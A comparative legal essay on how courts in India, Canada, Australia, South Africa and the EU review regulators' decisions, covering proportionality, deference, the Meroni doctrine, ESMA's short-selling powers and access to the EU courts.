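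The judges found that the RBI had clearly not considered any alternatives before it issued the circular. But during the case the court ordered the RBI to answer the exchanges' proposals point by point, and it did so in September 2019. It explained, for example, that requiring exchanges to hold more capital would not make the currencies easier to trace. The judges declined to examine how good these answers were, so the RBI's earlier failure to consider alternatives did not by itself decide the case.

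The judges decided the case on the lack of evidence of harm. In five years the RBI had not identified any bank that had lost money by serving an exchange, and the judges wanted "at least some empirical data". The RBI also kept saying that it had not banned virtual currencies. The government had two draft bills from its own committees, one to regulate the currencies and one to ban them.

This reasoning has a gap, because the judges counted only harm to banks when they assessed proportionality. The RBI had pointed to a fraud in which Indian investors lost around 20 billion rupees, and the judges had already accepted that it could protect such people. They also accepted that the RBI could act pre-emptively, but then faulted it for having no damage to show, although a regulator that acts early usually has none. They could have asked instead for a credible account of how the exchanges might harm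 banks, with evidence from other countries.

The court had overturned an RBI policy decision for the second time in recent years (Conventus Law, 2020). In May 2021 the RBI told banks to stop citing the circular to customers. The government did not push the draft ban through Parliament, but introduced a 30 per cent tax on gains in 2022 and brought the exchanges under the money-laundering rules in 2023. These measures were much closer to what the exchanges had asked for than to what the RBI had done.

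The next important case, *Akshay N Patel v. Reserve Bank of India* (2021), concerned a rule that stopped Indian middlemen from arranging sales between foreign countries of goods that could not be exported from India. A trader wanted to broker a sale of protective equipment from China to the United States during the pandemic. Justice Chandrachud went through all four steps, gave the RBI considerable deference and upheld the rule.

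### Canada looks at the reasons

*Canada (Minister of Citizenship and Immigration) v Vavilov* (2019) is the leading Canadian case on judicial review. Alexander Vavilov was born in Toronto to Russian spies living under false names. Children born in Canada are normally citizens unless their parents are diplomats or other employees of a foreign government. The registrar of citizenship decided that this exception covered spies and cancelled Vavilov's citizenship certificate. The Supreme Court of Canada found the decision unreasonable because the registrar had not addressed strong signs, in the statute and in international law, that the exception covered only parents with diplomatic immunity.

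The court used the case to restate the whole law of judicial review. Judges now presume that the standard is reasonableness, and a reasonable decision is "justified, transparent and intelligible", in the words of Law Times' *Rule of law requires correctness standard for constitutional questions*. They give no deference on constitutional questions, on legal questions that matter to the entire legal system, or on where one agency's powers end and another's begin. On other questions, they defer only if the regulator has given adequate reasons. Paul Daly, a law professor in Ottawa, writes in *2025 developments in administrative law relevant to energy law and regulation*, "If no reasons have been provided, no deference is possible." The reasons must respond to the statute, the evidence, the parties' arguments and the stakes for the people affected.

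Canadian review is much closer to American hard-look review than to German proportionality review. A Canadian judge checks the regulator's explanation for gaps and usually sends a bad decision back. The judge would not decide whether a heater ban, for instance, was the mildest measure that could work.

A Canadian case shows how a well-prepared agency can win. After an outbreak of avian flu at an ostrich farm in British Columbia, the Canadian Food Inspection Agency ordered the entire flock killed, under a policy of killing nearly all exposed birds. Some judges had previously reviewed such policies only for bad faith and similar abuses. In 2025 the Federal Court of Appeal dropped that rule and applied *Vavilov*, much as the Supreme Court had done for regulations a year earlier, but it still upheld the policy. According to Daly's review, the agency had considered and ruled out more targeted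 approaches, and had evidence about how the virus spreads and the risk to trade. The RBI gave its equivalent explanation only after a court ordered it to.

Canadian judges sometimes go beyond reviewing a tribunal's reasons and decide the legal question themselves. In *Pepa* (2025), an immigration tribunal refused to hear a woman's appeal against her removal because her visa had expired. It relied on precedents about a different provision and about revoked visas, without explaining why they applied. That was a good reason to send the case back, but the majority of the Supreme Court went on to decide for itself what the statute meant, which Daly called "stark-naked correctness review". He would have let the tribunal try again, since it knows more about how the immigration system works.

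### The Super Bowl and the limits of expertise

On the same day as *Vavilov*, the Supreme Court decided *Bell Canada v. Canada (Attorney General)* (2019), which involved the broadcasting regulator, the CRTC. For more than forty years, Canadian viewers of the Super Bowl had seen Canadian advertisements, because cable companies replaced the American station's signal with a local one. This let Canadian broadcasters charge more for advertising. But viewers complained about missing the famous American ads, and in 2016 the CRTC ordered an end to the practice for this one game.

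Bell and the National Football League appealed but lost in the Federal Court of Appeal, which thought Parliament had left the regulator to balance the competing aims of broadcasting policy, according to The Canadian Press (2019). The Supreme Court quashed the order by seven to two. The CRTC had relied on a power to order cable companies to carry particular channels and to attach conditions to those orders. The majority held that this power did not let it impose a condition on channels the companies already carried.

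The majority did not consider whether the order was sensible, well explained or proportionate. The Broadcasting Act gives companies a right of appeal on questions of law, and under *Vavilov* a court hearing such an appeal decides those questions for itself. The majority therefore did not defer to the CRTC's reading of its own statute, despite the regulator's decades of experience. Justices Abella and Karakatsanis would have upheld the order as reasonable. They thought the new approach made it too easy for judges to replace experts' decisions with their own, according to the court's summary of the two cases (Supreme Court of Canada, 2019).

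A regulator's expertise can therefore matter less than one line about appeals in its statute. But Parliament has limited control over review. In *Democracy Watch v. Canada (Attorney General)* (2026), the Supreme Court unanimously struck down a section barring courts from reviewing the federal ethics commissioner's findings of fact and law. The commissioner had cleared former prime minister Justin Trudeau of breaking conflict-of-interest rules. The government argued that the courts could not hear a challenge, but the judges held that the constitution guarantees review of whether public authorities acted lawfully. Members of Parliament can debate the commissioner's report but cannot rule on its legality. The guarantee applies to everything from regulations to individual decisions, according to Davies' *Canadian Constitution Guarantees Availability of Judicial Review* (2026).

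### Doré and the argument over Charter values

Canadian courts apply a kind of proportionality when a decision affects protections in the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms. *Doré v Barreau du Québec* (2012) concerned Gilles Doré, a Montreal lawyer who was criticised by a judge and replied with a private letter calling the judge loathsome and arrogant. The Barreau, which regulates Quebec's lawyers, reprimanded Doré, and he argued that the reprimand violated his freedom of expression.

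The Supreme Court upheld the reprimand and decided that *Oakes*, which it had designed for statutes, was poorly suited to individual decisions. The regulator must balance the Charter's protections against the aims of its statute, and the court asks whether the result is reasonable and proportionate. Critics thought this gave rights less protection, because *Oakes* requires the government to prove that a limit on a right is justified. Torys' *Doubling down on Doré* (2023) also found that the approach tends to make decisions easier to uphold.

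Justice Côté had been one of the sceptics, but in 2023 she wrote a unanimous judgment that reaffirmed *Doré* and made it stricter. A minister in the Northwest Territories had refused to let several children attend French-language schools. Their parents had no constitutional right to a place, so the court decided the case on "Charter values", the purposes behind the rights, which include preserving French-speaking communities. It held that the minister had given too much weight to cost and consistency and had not seriously considered what the children would contribute to the community. Canadian judges may not reweigh factors like this in ordinary reasonableness review.

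Daly (2026) argues in *The Charter in Administrative Decision-Making* that *Vavilov* has answered the critics' complaint about the burden of proof, because once the Charter is relevant, the decision-maker has to show in its reasons that it struck a proportionate balance. He cites a case in which a disciplinary panel recommended removing Julie Lauzon, a justice of the peace who had publicly criticised how bail courts worked. The panel had not properly weighed the harm to free expression against the benefit to the public, and Ontario's Court of Appeal refused to do the weighing for it.

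In Canada, a regulator can lose because it skipped the proportionality analysis, even if a proper analysis might have supported the same decision. By contrast, a minister in the British sanctions cases could win without having thought about rights. So even when Canadian courts use proportionality, they review the regulator's reasoning in much the same way as American courts do.

Arguments continue over what counts as a Charter value and who decides. According to law professor Mark Mancini's newsletter (*Issue #203*, 2026), courts decide for themselves whether a right applies and how far it extends, and some lower courts then review the decision-maker's balancing for reasonableness. Mancini welcomed a New Brunswick ruling that Charter values cannot reach further than the text of the right. The Supreme Court has agreed to hear that case, which concerns courthouse closures in a largely French-speaking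 area.

Another appeal involves an independent regulator directly. Two former Jehovah's Witnesses asked their congregations in British Columbia for records about themselves. The congregations argued that showing the records even to the privacy commissioner's adjudicator would violate their elders' Charter rights (The Canadian Press, *Supreme Court of Canada to look at request for religious records*, 2025). The Supreme Court of Canada heard the appeal on 9 October 2026 and reserved judgment, according to the docket for *John Vabuolas, et al. v. Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia*.

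### Why Australia keeps proportionality for the constitution

In *Minister for Immigration and Citizenship v Li* (2013), a cook had applied for a skilled worker's visa. The body that assessed her skills had made mistakes, and she asked the tribunal hearing her case to wait until they were corrected. The tribunal refused, saying only that she had been given enough opportunities to present her case. The High Court of Australia unanimously found the refusal unreasonable.

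Three of the five judges said that unreasonableness was not confined to the absurd decisions associated with *Wednesbury*. A decision can also fail if it lacks an "evident and intelligible justification", a standard close to the one in *Vavilov*. They accepted that an obviously disproportionate response might be unreasonable, and Chief Justice French gave the example of using a sledgehammer to crack a nut. But the three judges treated disproportion as only one sign of unreasonableness and did not adopt the four steps.

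Two years later, in *McCloy v New South Wales* (2015), a majority did adopt a structured proportionality test, but for deciding whether a statute burdens political communication too heavily. The High Court has kept the test out of ordinary judicial review mainly because the Australian constitution separates judicial power strictly from executive power. Justice Brennan explained in 1990 that courts enforce the legal limits of a power, and that the official alone decides how to use it within those limits. A judge who asks whether a regulator struck a fair balance comes close to making that decision for the regulator.

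Australia also lacks a national bill of rights, so courts often have no individual right to weigh. In *Comcare v Banerji* (2019), the immigration department had dismissed a public servant for anonymous tweets criticising its policies. The High Court held that the legislation behind the dismissal was proportionate. The court did not require the official who dismissed her to weigh her freedom of speech, because the constitutional freedom of political communication limits what laws Parliament can make and is not a personal right. In Canada, *Doré* would have required the official to weigh it.

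Australian courts do use proportionality in some cases. When a statute lets a public body make regulations for a particular purpose, courts can strike down regulations that are grossly out of proportion to that purpose. The High Court considered this test in 1989 when it upheld a ban on new zoos in a water catchment. Victoria, Queensland and the Australian Capital Territory also have human rights statutes that include a proportionality test.

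Judicial restraint disadvantages people less in Australia than it would elsewhere, because merits appeals there are unusually broad. Since 2024 most federal merits appeals have gone to the Administrative Review Tribunal, which can remake decisions without constitutional difficulty because it belongs to the executive branch.

### Respect for experts in South Africa

South Africa's constitution gives everyone a right to administrative action that is "lawful, reasonable and procedurally fair". The drafters of the statute implementing this right considered making disproportionality a separate ground of review, but Parliament left it out. Judges therefore consider proportionality, if at all, as part of reasonableness.

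In *Bato Star Fishing v Minister of Environmental Affairs* (2004), a black-owned company complained that officials had given it too small a share of the hake quota. The statute required them to open up an industry that apartheid had reserved largely for white-owned firms, but to conserve fish and keep the industry stable as well. The officials had moved a modest part of the quota from established companies to newer ones.

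The Constitutional Court upheld the allocation. Justice O'Regan said that judges must respect a decision that balances competing interests if the person making it has specific expertise. Where a statute sets a goal but not the means, the court should respect the decision-maker's choice of means. But she said a court can still intervene, however complex the decision, if the measure will not reasonably achieve its goal, if the facts do not support it, or if it is unreasonable in light of the reasons given.

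This division of labour is sensible because an expert's view on how many tonnes of hake to move deserves considerable weight, but a judge can still ask whether the transfer will help newcomers at all. In effect, O'Regan kept the rational connection step, added a check on evidence and reasons, and left the fair balance mostly to the officials. Despite its respect for officials' decisions, the same court rejected a cap on pharmacists' dispensing fees in 2005, partly because of the danger to rural pharmacies.

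### The rights a business can use

Commonwealth courts have no single approach to proportionality, and much of the difference comes from what each constitution protects. India's protects trade, so a company whose business a regulator destroys can get all four steps of the review, as long as a citizen joins the case. The heater manufacturer would get all four steps in India but would probably still lose, because its regulator could point to twelve deaths, whereas the RBI could not point to one damaged bank.

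A Canadian regulator may face a stricter test for banning advertisements for the heater than for banning the heater itself. Canada's Charter protects neither property nor the freedom to trade, so the manufacturer could challenge a ban on the heater only under ordinary reasonableness review, by attacking the regulator's explanation. But the Charter does protect commercial speech. If the regulator left the heater on sale and banned advertisements for it, the manufacturer could demand a proportionate balance between its freedom of expression and the regulator's aims.

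## What did the EU Court of Justice decide about ESMA's power to ban short selling?

The best-known EU case on a regulator's powers began in May 2012, when the United Kingdom, then still a member state, asked the EU Court of Justice in Luxembourg to annul a power given to the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's agency for financial markets. The power allowed ESMA to restrict or ban short selling anywhere in the EU, and ESMA had not yet used it. Most of the people who sued in Britain and the Commonwealth, by contrast, objected to something a public body had already done.

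A short seller sells shares they don't own, usually after borrowing them, and hopes to buy them back at a lower price. Someone who sells 100 borrowed shares at €10 and buys them back at €6 makes €400, less the cost of borrowing. Short selling is useful because it gives traders a reason to look for overvalued companies. But in a panic, heavy short selling can push down a bank's share price and frighten its lenders. In August 2011, regulators in France, Italy, Spain and Belgium banned short sales of bank shares, while Britain's did not.

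The EU then adopted common rules in Regulation 236/2012, which left most decisions to national authorities. As an exception, Article 28 allowed ESMA in an emergency to make traders disclose their short positions, attach conditions to short sales or prohibit them, and its measures overrode those of national authorities. The British government had unsuccessfully opposed Article 28 during the negotiations. European Law Blog's *The legal limits to 'agencification' in the EU?* suspected that Britain cared more about its financial industry than about the EU's constitution. That is quite likely, but Britain's legal objections still needed an answer.

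### A scrap levy and a pension

Britain based its main objection on *Meroni v High Authority* (1958). The High Authority, forerunner of the European Commission, wanted to keep scrap metal cheap for steelmakers. A private company under Belgian law ran the compulsory scheme that paid for this, and Meroni, an Italian steel company, refused to pay its bill. As Scholten and van Rijsbergen explain in *The Limits of Agencification in the European Union*, the Court found this delegation illegal, though it did not object to delegating to outside bodies as such.

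The High Authority could delegate "clearly defined executive powers" if judges could check their use strictly against objective criteria. It could not delegate discretion wide enough to make economic policy, because that "replaces the choices of the delegator by the choices of the delegate". This rule, now called the Meroni doctrine, protects the division of powers in the treaties. Voters and governments agreed which institutions would make certain decisions, and those institutions should not pass them on.

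*Romano* (1981) added a second restriction. A committee of national officials had set the exchange rate used to calculate how much pension a migrant worker could keep. The Court held that such a committee could not adopt "acts having the force of law". Lawyers took this to mean that agencies could not make binding general rules.

EU lawmakers created agencies anyway. Scholten and van Rijsbergen counted at least 35 in 2014, up from ten in 2000. Simoncini (2025), in *Eroding Meroni*, describes how lawmakers formally complied with the doctrine while relying more and more on agencies' expertise. Financial agencies draft technical standards, which the Commission then adopts with little freedom to change them. Agencies also issue non-binding guidelines, but a national authority or company that departs from them may have to explain why publicly. Aviation manufacturers treat the aviation agency's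 detailed product codes as binding, although the codes lack the force of law.

Article 28 was more open about what it did. If ESMA banned short selling, the ban was law, and the agency had made it.

### Britain's four arguments

Britain argued that Article 28 gave ESMA very large political discretion, contrary to *Meroni*, and let it make general rules with the force of law, contrary to *Romano*. It also pointed to Articles 290 and 291 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which provide for lawmakers to delegate powers to the Commission but do not mention agencies. Finally, it argued that Article 114 of the treaty, which lets the EU harmonise national laws for the single market, was the wrong legal basis for a power to give orders to individual traders.

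Before the judges decided the case, Advocate General Niilo Jääskinen, an independent legal adviser to the Court, published an opinion in September 2013. He advised them to annul Article 28, but only because of its legal basis, Article 114. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General Jääskinen considers that Article 28 of the Short Selling Regulation* (2013), he had no objection in principle to agencies making binding decisions under Article 114. He objected that Article 28 applied when a national authority disagreed with ESMA or failed to act, and then replaced the national decision with an EU one, which he did not think harmonised anything.

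Jääskinen thought the EU needed such a power and suggested Article 352 as its proper legal basis. That article requires every government to agree, so Britain could have vetoed the power. It also requires the Commission to alert national parliaments. Article 114 requires only a qualified majority of governments. On *Meroni* he sided with ESMA, because lawmakers had already made "the essential value judgments" and had defined what the agency could do, how and for how long.

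The judges rejected all four British arguments on 22 January 2014. On Article 114, they said lawmakers have discretion over how to harmonise, especially in technical fields. Common rules may not produce a common market if national authorities apply them differently in a crisis. Lawmakers could therefore give an expert agency the power to step in quickly, including by issuing decisions directed at particular traders.

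Repasi (2014) thought this corrected a misleading opinion. His *Assessment of the Judgment of the European Court of Justice*, written for a member of the European Parliament, argued that Jääskinen had overlooked that ESMA would be applying standards the regulation had already harmonised. Howell (2014), in *The European Court of Justice selling us short?*, thought the judgment was too brief and did not fully engage with Jääskinen's arguments. The judges' reasoning makes sense for markets, because a ban in Paris achieves little if the same trade is legal in Milan. But it means that a majority of governments can give an agency power over the national regulator of a country that voted against it. Jääskinen had offered a way to avoid that, which deserved a fuller reply from the Court.

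On Articles 290 and 291, the judges accepted that the treaties do not expressly allow lawmakers to give powers to agencies. But they held that several provisions "presuppose that such a possibility exists", because those provisions let people challenge agencies' acts in the EU courts. They answered the *Romano* argument similarly, reasoning that agencies must be able to adopt acts "of general application" because Article 277 mentions such acts by agencies.

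This argument is rather thin, because a right to challenge an act in court does not give anyone the power to adopt it. The judges had a better point about history. The EU courts could not review the acts of the bodies in the earlier cases, but the Lisbon Treaty, in force since 2009, expressly lets them review agencies' acts. Simoncini calls this part of the judgment underdeveloped, and commentators disagreed about its effect on *Romano*. Repasi thought the Lisbon Treaty had overruled *Romano*, while European Law Blog interpreted the judgment as saying that Article 28 complied with it.

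### The conditions that saved the power

On *Meroni* itself, the judges noted that the scrap scheme had relied on private bodies, whereas EU lawmakers had created ESMA. They also relied heavily on the limits in Article 28. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The power of the European Securities and Markets Authority to adopt emergency measures* (2014) sets them out:

- There must be a threat to the financial markets or to the stability of the EU's financial system, with effects across borders.
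- National authorities must have done nothing about the threat, or their measures must have proved inadequate.
- ESMA must consider how far its own measure would deal with the threat or help national authorities monitor it.
- The measure must not create a risk of regulatory arbitrage, which means traders moving their business to wherever the rules are weakest.
- It must not harm the efficiency of the markets out of proportion to its benefits, for example by making shares harder to trade or leaving traders uncertain.
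- ESMA must consult the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors dangers to the financial system as a whole, and must notify the national authorities concerned.
- ESMA must review the measure at least every three months, so it can only be temporary.

The Commission can also specify which events count as a threat. The judges concluded that ESMA's power was "precisely delineated and amenable to judicial review".

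"Precisely" overstates how exact the conditions are. A judge can easily check whether ESMA consulted the right body or carried out the three-month review. It is much harder to judge whether a 12 per cent fall in bank shares threatens the stability of the financial system, and a judge will hesitate to contradict market supervisors who say it does. The list is still useful, because ESMA has to produce an argument and some evidence on each point, and a trader's lawyers can attack the weakest one.

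The case was only about whether lawmakers could give ESMA the power, and there was no ESMA decision for the judges to test for proportionality. A hedge fund challenging a ban could rely on the condition about market efficiency, which looks a lot like the fair balance step, and could also argue that a disclosure rule would have worked as well. The 2014 judgment does not settle how closely the EU courts would examine either argument.

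ESMA first used Article 28 on 16 March 2020, as share prices collapsed at the start of the pandemic. It tightened disclosure rules rather than banning short selling. Investors already had to tell their national authority when a net short position reached 0.2 per cent of a company's share capital, and ESMA lowered the threshold to 0.1 per cent. It renewed the measure three times and let it lapse in March 2021. National authorities in Austria, Belgium, France, Greece, Italy and Spain imposed their own bans in spring 2020 and lifted them in May.

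In January 2022 a Commission regulation made the lower threshold permanent. ESMA had acted quickly and temporarily, and a politically accountable institution then made the lasting rule, which is roughly how *Meroni* is supposed to work.

### Who sold Banco Popular?

The Court gave its ESMA judgment while EU lawmakers were negotiating rules for failing banks. Repasi reports that opponents of a central EU authority had used *Meroni* as one of their main arguments. He thought the judgment had answered that argument, provided that lawmakers defined the new powers clearly. The lawmakers were more cautious. They created an agency, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), to draw up resolution schemes, which are plans for selling, restructuring or partly closing a failing bank, but a scheme takes effect only if the Commission endorses it. The Council of national ministers is sometimes involved in the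 decision too.

The SRB used this procedure for the first time in June 2017. The European Central Bank (ECB) declared that Banco Popular, Spain's sixth largest banking group, was failing or likely to fail. The next day the SRB transferred the bank to its rival Santander for one euro, and the Commission approved the scheme in less than an hour. Account holders lost nothing, but shareholders lost their entire investment. Shareholders and some creditors went to court, arguing that the agency had made the decision and the Commission had rubber-stamped it.

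The General Court, which hears companies' cases before any appeal to the Court of Justice, dismissed five of these actions in 2022. It held that the SRB had done the technical work and the Commission had exercised the discretion. Commission staff had taken part informally in the SRB's preparations, so the Commission knew enough to make a real choice within the hour.

Simoncini reports two good objections from other scholars. Merijn Chamon pointed out that the High Authority had an observer with a veto on the boards that ran the scrap scheme, yet the Court still ruled against the scheme in *Meroni*. Filipe Brito Bastos objected that the Commission's reasons largely referred back to the SRB's. If the Commission can adopt all of the agency's reasons, a court cannot tell whether the Commission considered the matter or just signed.

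In *Commission v SRB* (2024), the Court of Justice overturned the General Court's division of labour. It held that the discretionary parts of a scheme are "inextricably linked to the more technical aspects of resolution". A scheme has no binding effect until the Commission endorses it, so anyone who objects must challenge the Commission's decision. The Spanish foundation that brought the case had sued only the SRB, so the Court dismissed its claim as inadmissible, seven years after the sale.

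The Court's position is a bit awkward. It said that nobody can separate the technical choices from the discretionary ones when deciding whom to sue, but also that the arrangement satisfies *Meroni* because the Commission makes the final assessment of the discretionary ones. The best defence is that the Commission endorses the whole scheme and therefore answers for all of it. The Commission gave its endorsement within an hour, which makes that defence less convincing.

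The Court then had to decide what happens when the SRB declines to act. In February 2018 the US Treasury proposed to designate ABLV, a Latvian bank, as a primary money-laundering concern, and ABLV could no longer make payments in dollars. Ten days later the ECB concluded that the bank was failing or likely to fail. The SRB agreed, but decided that rescuing or restructuring ABLV was not necessary in the public interest. ABLV argued that the SRB had no power to make that decision.

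In December 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected that argument. To refuse a scheme, the Single Resolution Board (SRB) only has to find that one of the legal conditions for it is missing. It does not have to choose how to resolve the bank, and it does not spend money or impose measures. The Court thought this left the SRB much less discretion than adopting a scheme would, so *Meroni* did not require the Commission's approval.

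This is a sensible reading of the regulation, but it explains discretion less convincingly. The regulator answers the same question about the public interest whether it approves a resolution or refuses one. A refusal can mean the end of a bank, and many people can lose their jobs and investments. ABLV did at least get its arguments heard, because there was no Commission decision that it should have challenged instead.

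### Getting into court

The judges approved ESMA's power partly because courts could review its use, but this is little comfort to a company that the courts won't hear. Governments and the main EU institutions can challenge an agency's acts without showing that the acts affect them. A company has to fit into one of three categories:

1. The agency addressed the act to the company.
2. The act concerns the company directly and individually. Under *Plaumann* (1963), "individually" means that it singles the company out much as if it were the addressee.
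3. The act is a general rule, other than legislation, that concerns the company directly and needs no implementing measures. The Lisbon Treaty added this category.

The company also has only two months to sue. Some agencies have an internal board of appeal, which certain applicants must use first.

These rules can work badly together, as the case of RWE and Uniper shows. The two German energy companies sell balancing energy, the electricity that grid operators buy at short notice to keep supply and demand equal. In 2022 the EU's energy agency, ACER, capped the price on European balancing platforms at €15,000 per megawatt-hour for four years, down from a technical limit of about €99,999. ACER addressed its decision to the grid operators, but RWE and Uniper challenged it before ACER's Board of Appeal.

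The Board turned the companies away because the cap affected every seller in the same way. In June 2025 the General Court agreed, and said the companies should have come straight to it under the third category. They had asked it to annul ACER's original decision as an alternative, but they had missed the two-month deadline. They did not appeal, so three years after ACER imposed the cap, they still had no ruling on whether it was justified.

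Burelli (2026), in *Judicial Protection in the EU Energy Market*, criticises this result. Boards of appeal can fully re-examine an agency's technical work, while the General Court gives it only limited review. Yet the Board can't hear challenges to the complicated market-wide rules, which most need a second look from experts. A careful company now has to file and pay for two cases. The General Court called this a complication, but Burelli is right that it is worse, because a company can lose its case through an understandable mistake about which kind of act it is challenging.

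Anyone challenging ESMA faces the same problem, because its board of appeal has similar limits. A fund challenging a short-selling ban would have to decide quickly whether the ban was a general rule or an individual decision. Since Article 28 measures need renewing every three months, the ban would probably end long before the judgment.

Sberbank, the Russian bank, also failed in its challenge to a resolution scheme for part of its European business. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Seventh Chamber)* (2025) followed *Commission v SRB* and held that the SRB's scheme was only a preparatory act and that the Commission's endorsement did not directly concern Sberbank. The bank therefore could not challenge either one.

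WhatsApp was eventually more successful. Ireland's data protection authority had investigated how clearly WhatsApp told people what it did with their data. Other national authorities objected to the Irish draft decision, so the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the EU body that settles such disputes, issued a binding decision in July 2021. The EDPB found additional infringements and required higher fines. The Irish authority then fined WhatsApp €225 million.

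WhatsApp challenged the fine in Ireland and the EDPB's decision in the General Court. The General Court refused to hear the case because it considered the EDPB's decision an intermediate step that was not enforceable against WhatsApp. In February 2026 the Court of Justice of the European Union reversed that ruling, because the decision was the EDPB's final position on the dispute and the Irish authority had no freedom to depart from it. The Court sent the case back to the General Court, which had still not considered whether the EDPB was right four and a half years after the EDPB's decision.

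In both the SRB and WhatsApp cases, the principle is that a company should sue over the act that binds someone, whether or not it comes last in the procedure. The EDPB's decision bound the Irish authority immediately, while the SRB's scheme bound nobody without the Commission's endorsement. The principle is reasonable, but applicants have had to learn it by losing cases.

Courts review agencies' non-binding guidelines through a different procedure. As Simoncini explains, a company cannot ask the EU courts directly to annul them, but a national court can ask the Court of Justice whether they are valid. A French banking federation challenged guidelines from the European Banking Authority this way in 2021. The Court examined the guidelines and upheld them. In another case that year, it found one of the Authority's recommendations invalid.

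The EU courts can review agencies' powers, but a particular company may have no way to ask for that review. Even a company that can bring a case may not persuade the judges to examine an expert assessment closely, as Crédit lyonnais found in its dispute with the ECB.

### Does the EU still need Meroni?

Simoncini thinks the doctrine rests on a distinction that does not hold. Courts ask whether an agency's choices are political or technical, but technical assessments "are not neutral and may require some value judgments". In February 2019, for example, Germany's financial regulator banned new short positions in Wirecard, a payments company, and ESMA formally supported the ban. Officials needed expertise to assess the threat to the market, but they also had to decide how much to protect a company from its critics. Wirecard collapsed the next year, after it emerged that €1.9 billion of its cash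 probably did not exist.

Simoncini also finds two models in the judgments. The ESMA ruling lets an agency act alone if lawmakers have set clear conditions, while *Commission v SRB* requires it to share the decision with the Commission. Lawmakers designing a new agency cannot easily tell which model they need, though more discretion seems to require more involvement by the Commission. Simoncini would have judges accept an agency's discretion wherever lawmakers have already set the priorities and made the main policy choices. Lawmakers would then have to spell out who is responsible for what in each procedure.

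Her criticism is persuasive, but her solution keeps more of *Meroni* than it appears to, because a court would still have to decide which policy choices were important enough for lawmakers to make themselves. That test is close to Jääskinen's reason for accepting ESMA's power.

There are good reasons to keep some limit of this kind. Scholten and van Rijsbergen thought the Court had been too lenient in the ESMA case, because it neither clarified how much power agencies may have nor pushed lawmakers and governments to settle the question. They found that agencies' accountability arrangements varied widely, often for no stated reason. Agencies had twelve procedures for appointing directors and five for removing them, and the agency for plant varieties did not have to send an annual report to the EU's representative institutions.

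A limit on delegation also gives lawmakers a reason to write conditions like those in Article 28. Without them, a judge has very little to compare an agency's decision with. Some national courts care about the limit too. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, for example, accepted the banking union in 2019 only on a strict reading of the powers involved.

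## How far do EU judges second-guess expert authorities?

EU judges decide for themselves what the law means and whether a simple fact is true. They are more cautious about second-guessing an authority that has discretion. *Opinion of Advocate General Emiliou delivered on 27 October 2022* distinguishes two kinds of discretion. Policy discretion covers choices that lawmakers have left to the authority, such as whether to impose sanctions on someone. Technical discretion arises when applying a legal term requires a complicated expert judgment, such as whether a country risks an excessive deficit.

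EU courts strike down a policy choice as disproportionate only if it is manifestly inappropriate to its aim. They annul an expert judgment only if it contains a manifest error of assessment, meaning that it is plainly wrong. Since 1991 they have also required authorities to examine the relevant facts carefully, and in later rulings they required evidence that can support the conclusion. These duties give applicants a much better chance than the wording of the two tests suggests, and bring EU review close to American hard-look review.

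### Hormones in beef

In the 1980s the European Community, the EU's predecessor, banned farmers from using certain hormones to fatten cattle. Makers of veterinary medicines argued that the ban had no scientific basis, would create a black market, and went further than necessary because labels on the meat would have been enough.

In *Fedesa* (1990), a challenge to a ban on hormones in livestock farming, the Court of Justice began with a demanding proportionality test, under which a measure had to be the mildest suitable one and could not impose excessive burdens. In the next paragraph it gave up most of this test, holding that because farm policy involved political responsibilities, it would intervene only if the ban was manifestly inappropriate. It accepted without much discussion that lawmakers could think labels inadequate, and held that the ban's aims justified even substantial losses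 for some traders.

This would discourage the heater manufacturer, whose whole case is that a label would be enough. Its best argument is that *Fedesa* concerned legislation. Emiliou thought judges should give lawmakers more latitude because voters elected them, and should protect people more carefully when an authority makes a decision about one company. An independent regulator therefore has a weaker claim to the *Fedesa* standard than a legislature.

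EU courts still apply this standard to legislation. In November 2025 the General Court dismissed Amazon's challenge to an EU law that puts extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users. Amazon objected, among other things, to publishing a searchable archive of the advertisements on its site. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's digest of the case, the judges accepted that the duties interfered with Amazon's freedom to run its business and could be costly. They also considered opening the archive only to researchers and authorities, but thought this would make it harder to prevent the risks. They gave Amazon's alternatives more attention than the Court had given to meat labels in 1990, but they applied the same test and found that the law was not manifestly inappropriate.

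### A microscope, an antibiotic and a bottle machine

The duty of careful examination comes from a customs dispute. The Technical University of Munich had imported an electron microscope from Japan, and it was exempt from import duty only if nobody in the Community made an equivalent. The Commission refused the exemption after consulting a group of experts, who thought that a European company made one.

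In *Technische Universität München* (1991), the Court of Justice could not easily judge which of two microscopes was better, so it reviewed how the Commission had reached its decision. The Commission could not show that its experts knew the relevant fields of science. It had not let the university explain what it needed the microscope for, and it did not explain its decision well enough for anyone to check it. The Court held that when an authority has discretion, procedural guarantees are even more important, including the duty to examine every relevant aspect of the case carefully and impartially. It ruled against the Commission without comparing the microscopes itself.

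In *Pfizer* (2002), the authority had rejected good scientific advice. EU ministers had banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic used in animal feed, because they feared that resistant bacteria would spread to people. The EU's own scientific committee had advised that the evidence did not justify a ban. The General Court, then called the Court of First Instance, held that the ministers could disagree with the committee, because scientists have no mandate to exercise public power. But the ministers had to give reasons of at least the same scientific standard as the advice. They could act before the science was certain, though not on a purely hypothetical risk. The court examined the evidence at great length and upheld the ban.

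This is a reasonable compromise between a duty to follow the committee, which would have let the advisers make the decisions, and a right to ignore it, which would have made its advice pointless. The weakness is that a judge has to decide whether an argument is scientific enough, which is hard to do without some view of the science.

The Commission lost *Tetra Laval* (2005). Tetra Laval, which dominated the market for drinks cartons, wanted to buy Sidel, a French maker of machines for producing plastic bottles. The Commission blocked the deal because it predicted that Tetra Laval would use its strength in cartons to take over the market for bottle machines. The General Court annulled the decision, and the Commission argued on appeal that the judges had demanded too much proof.

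The Court of Justice disagreed. Although the Commission had discretion over economic questions, judges still had to review how it had interpreted the data. They had to check whether the evidence was accurate, reliable and consistent, whether it included everything needed to assess a complex situation, and whether it could support the conclusions. A prediction needed particular care because it rested on a chain of events that had not happened yet. *Intensity of Judicial Review of the European Central Bank's Supervisory Decisions* (Magliari, 2019) places the case in a line of merger rulings in which the judges became less deferential while keeping the old formula that they do not replace the authority's assessment with their own.

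### What makes an error manifest

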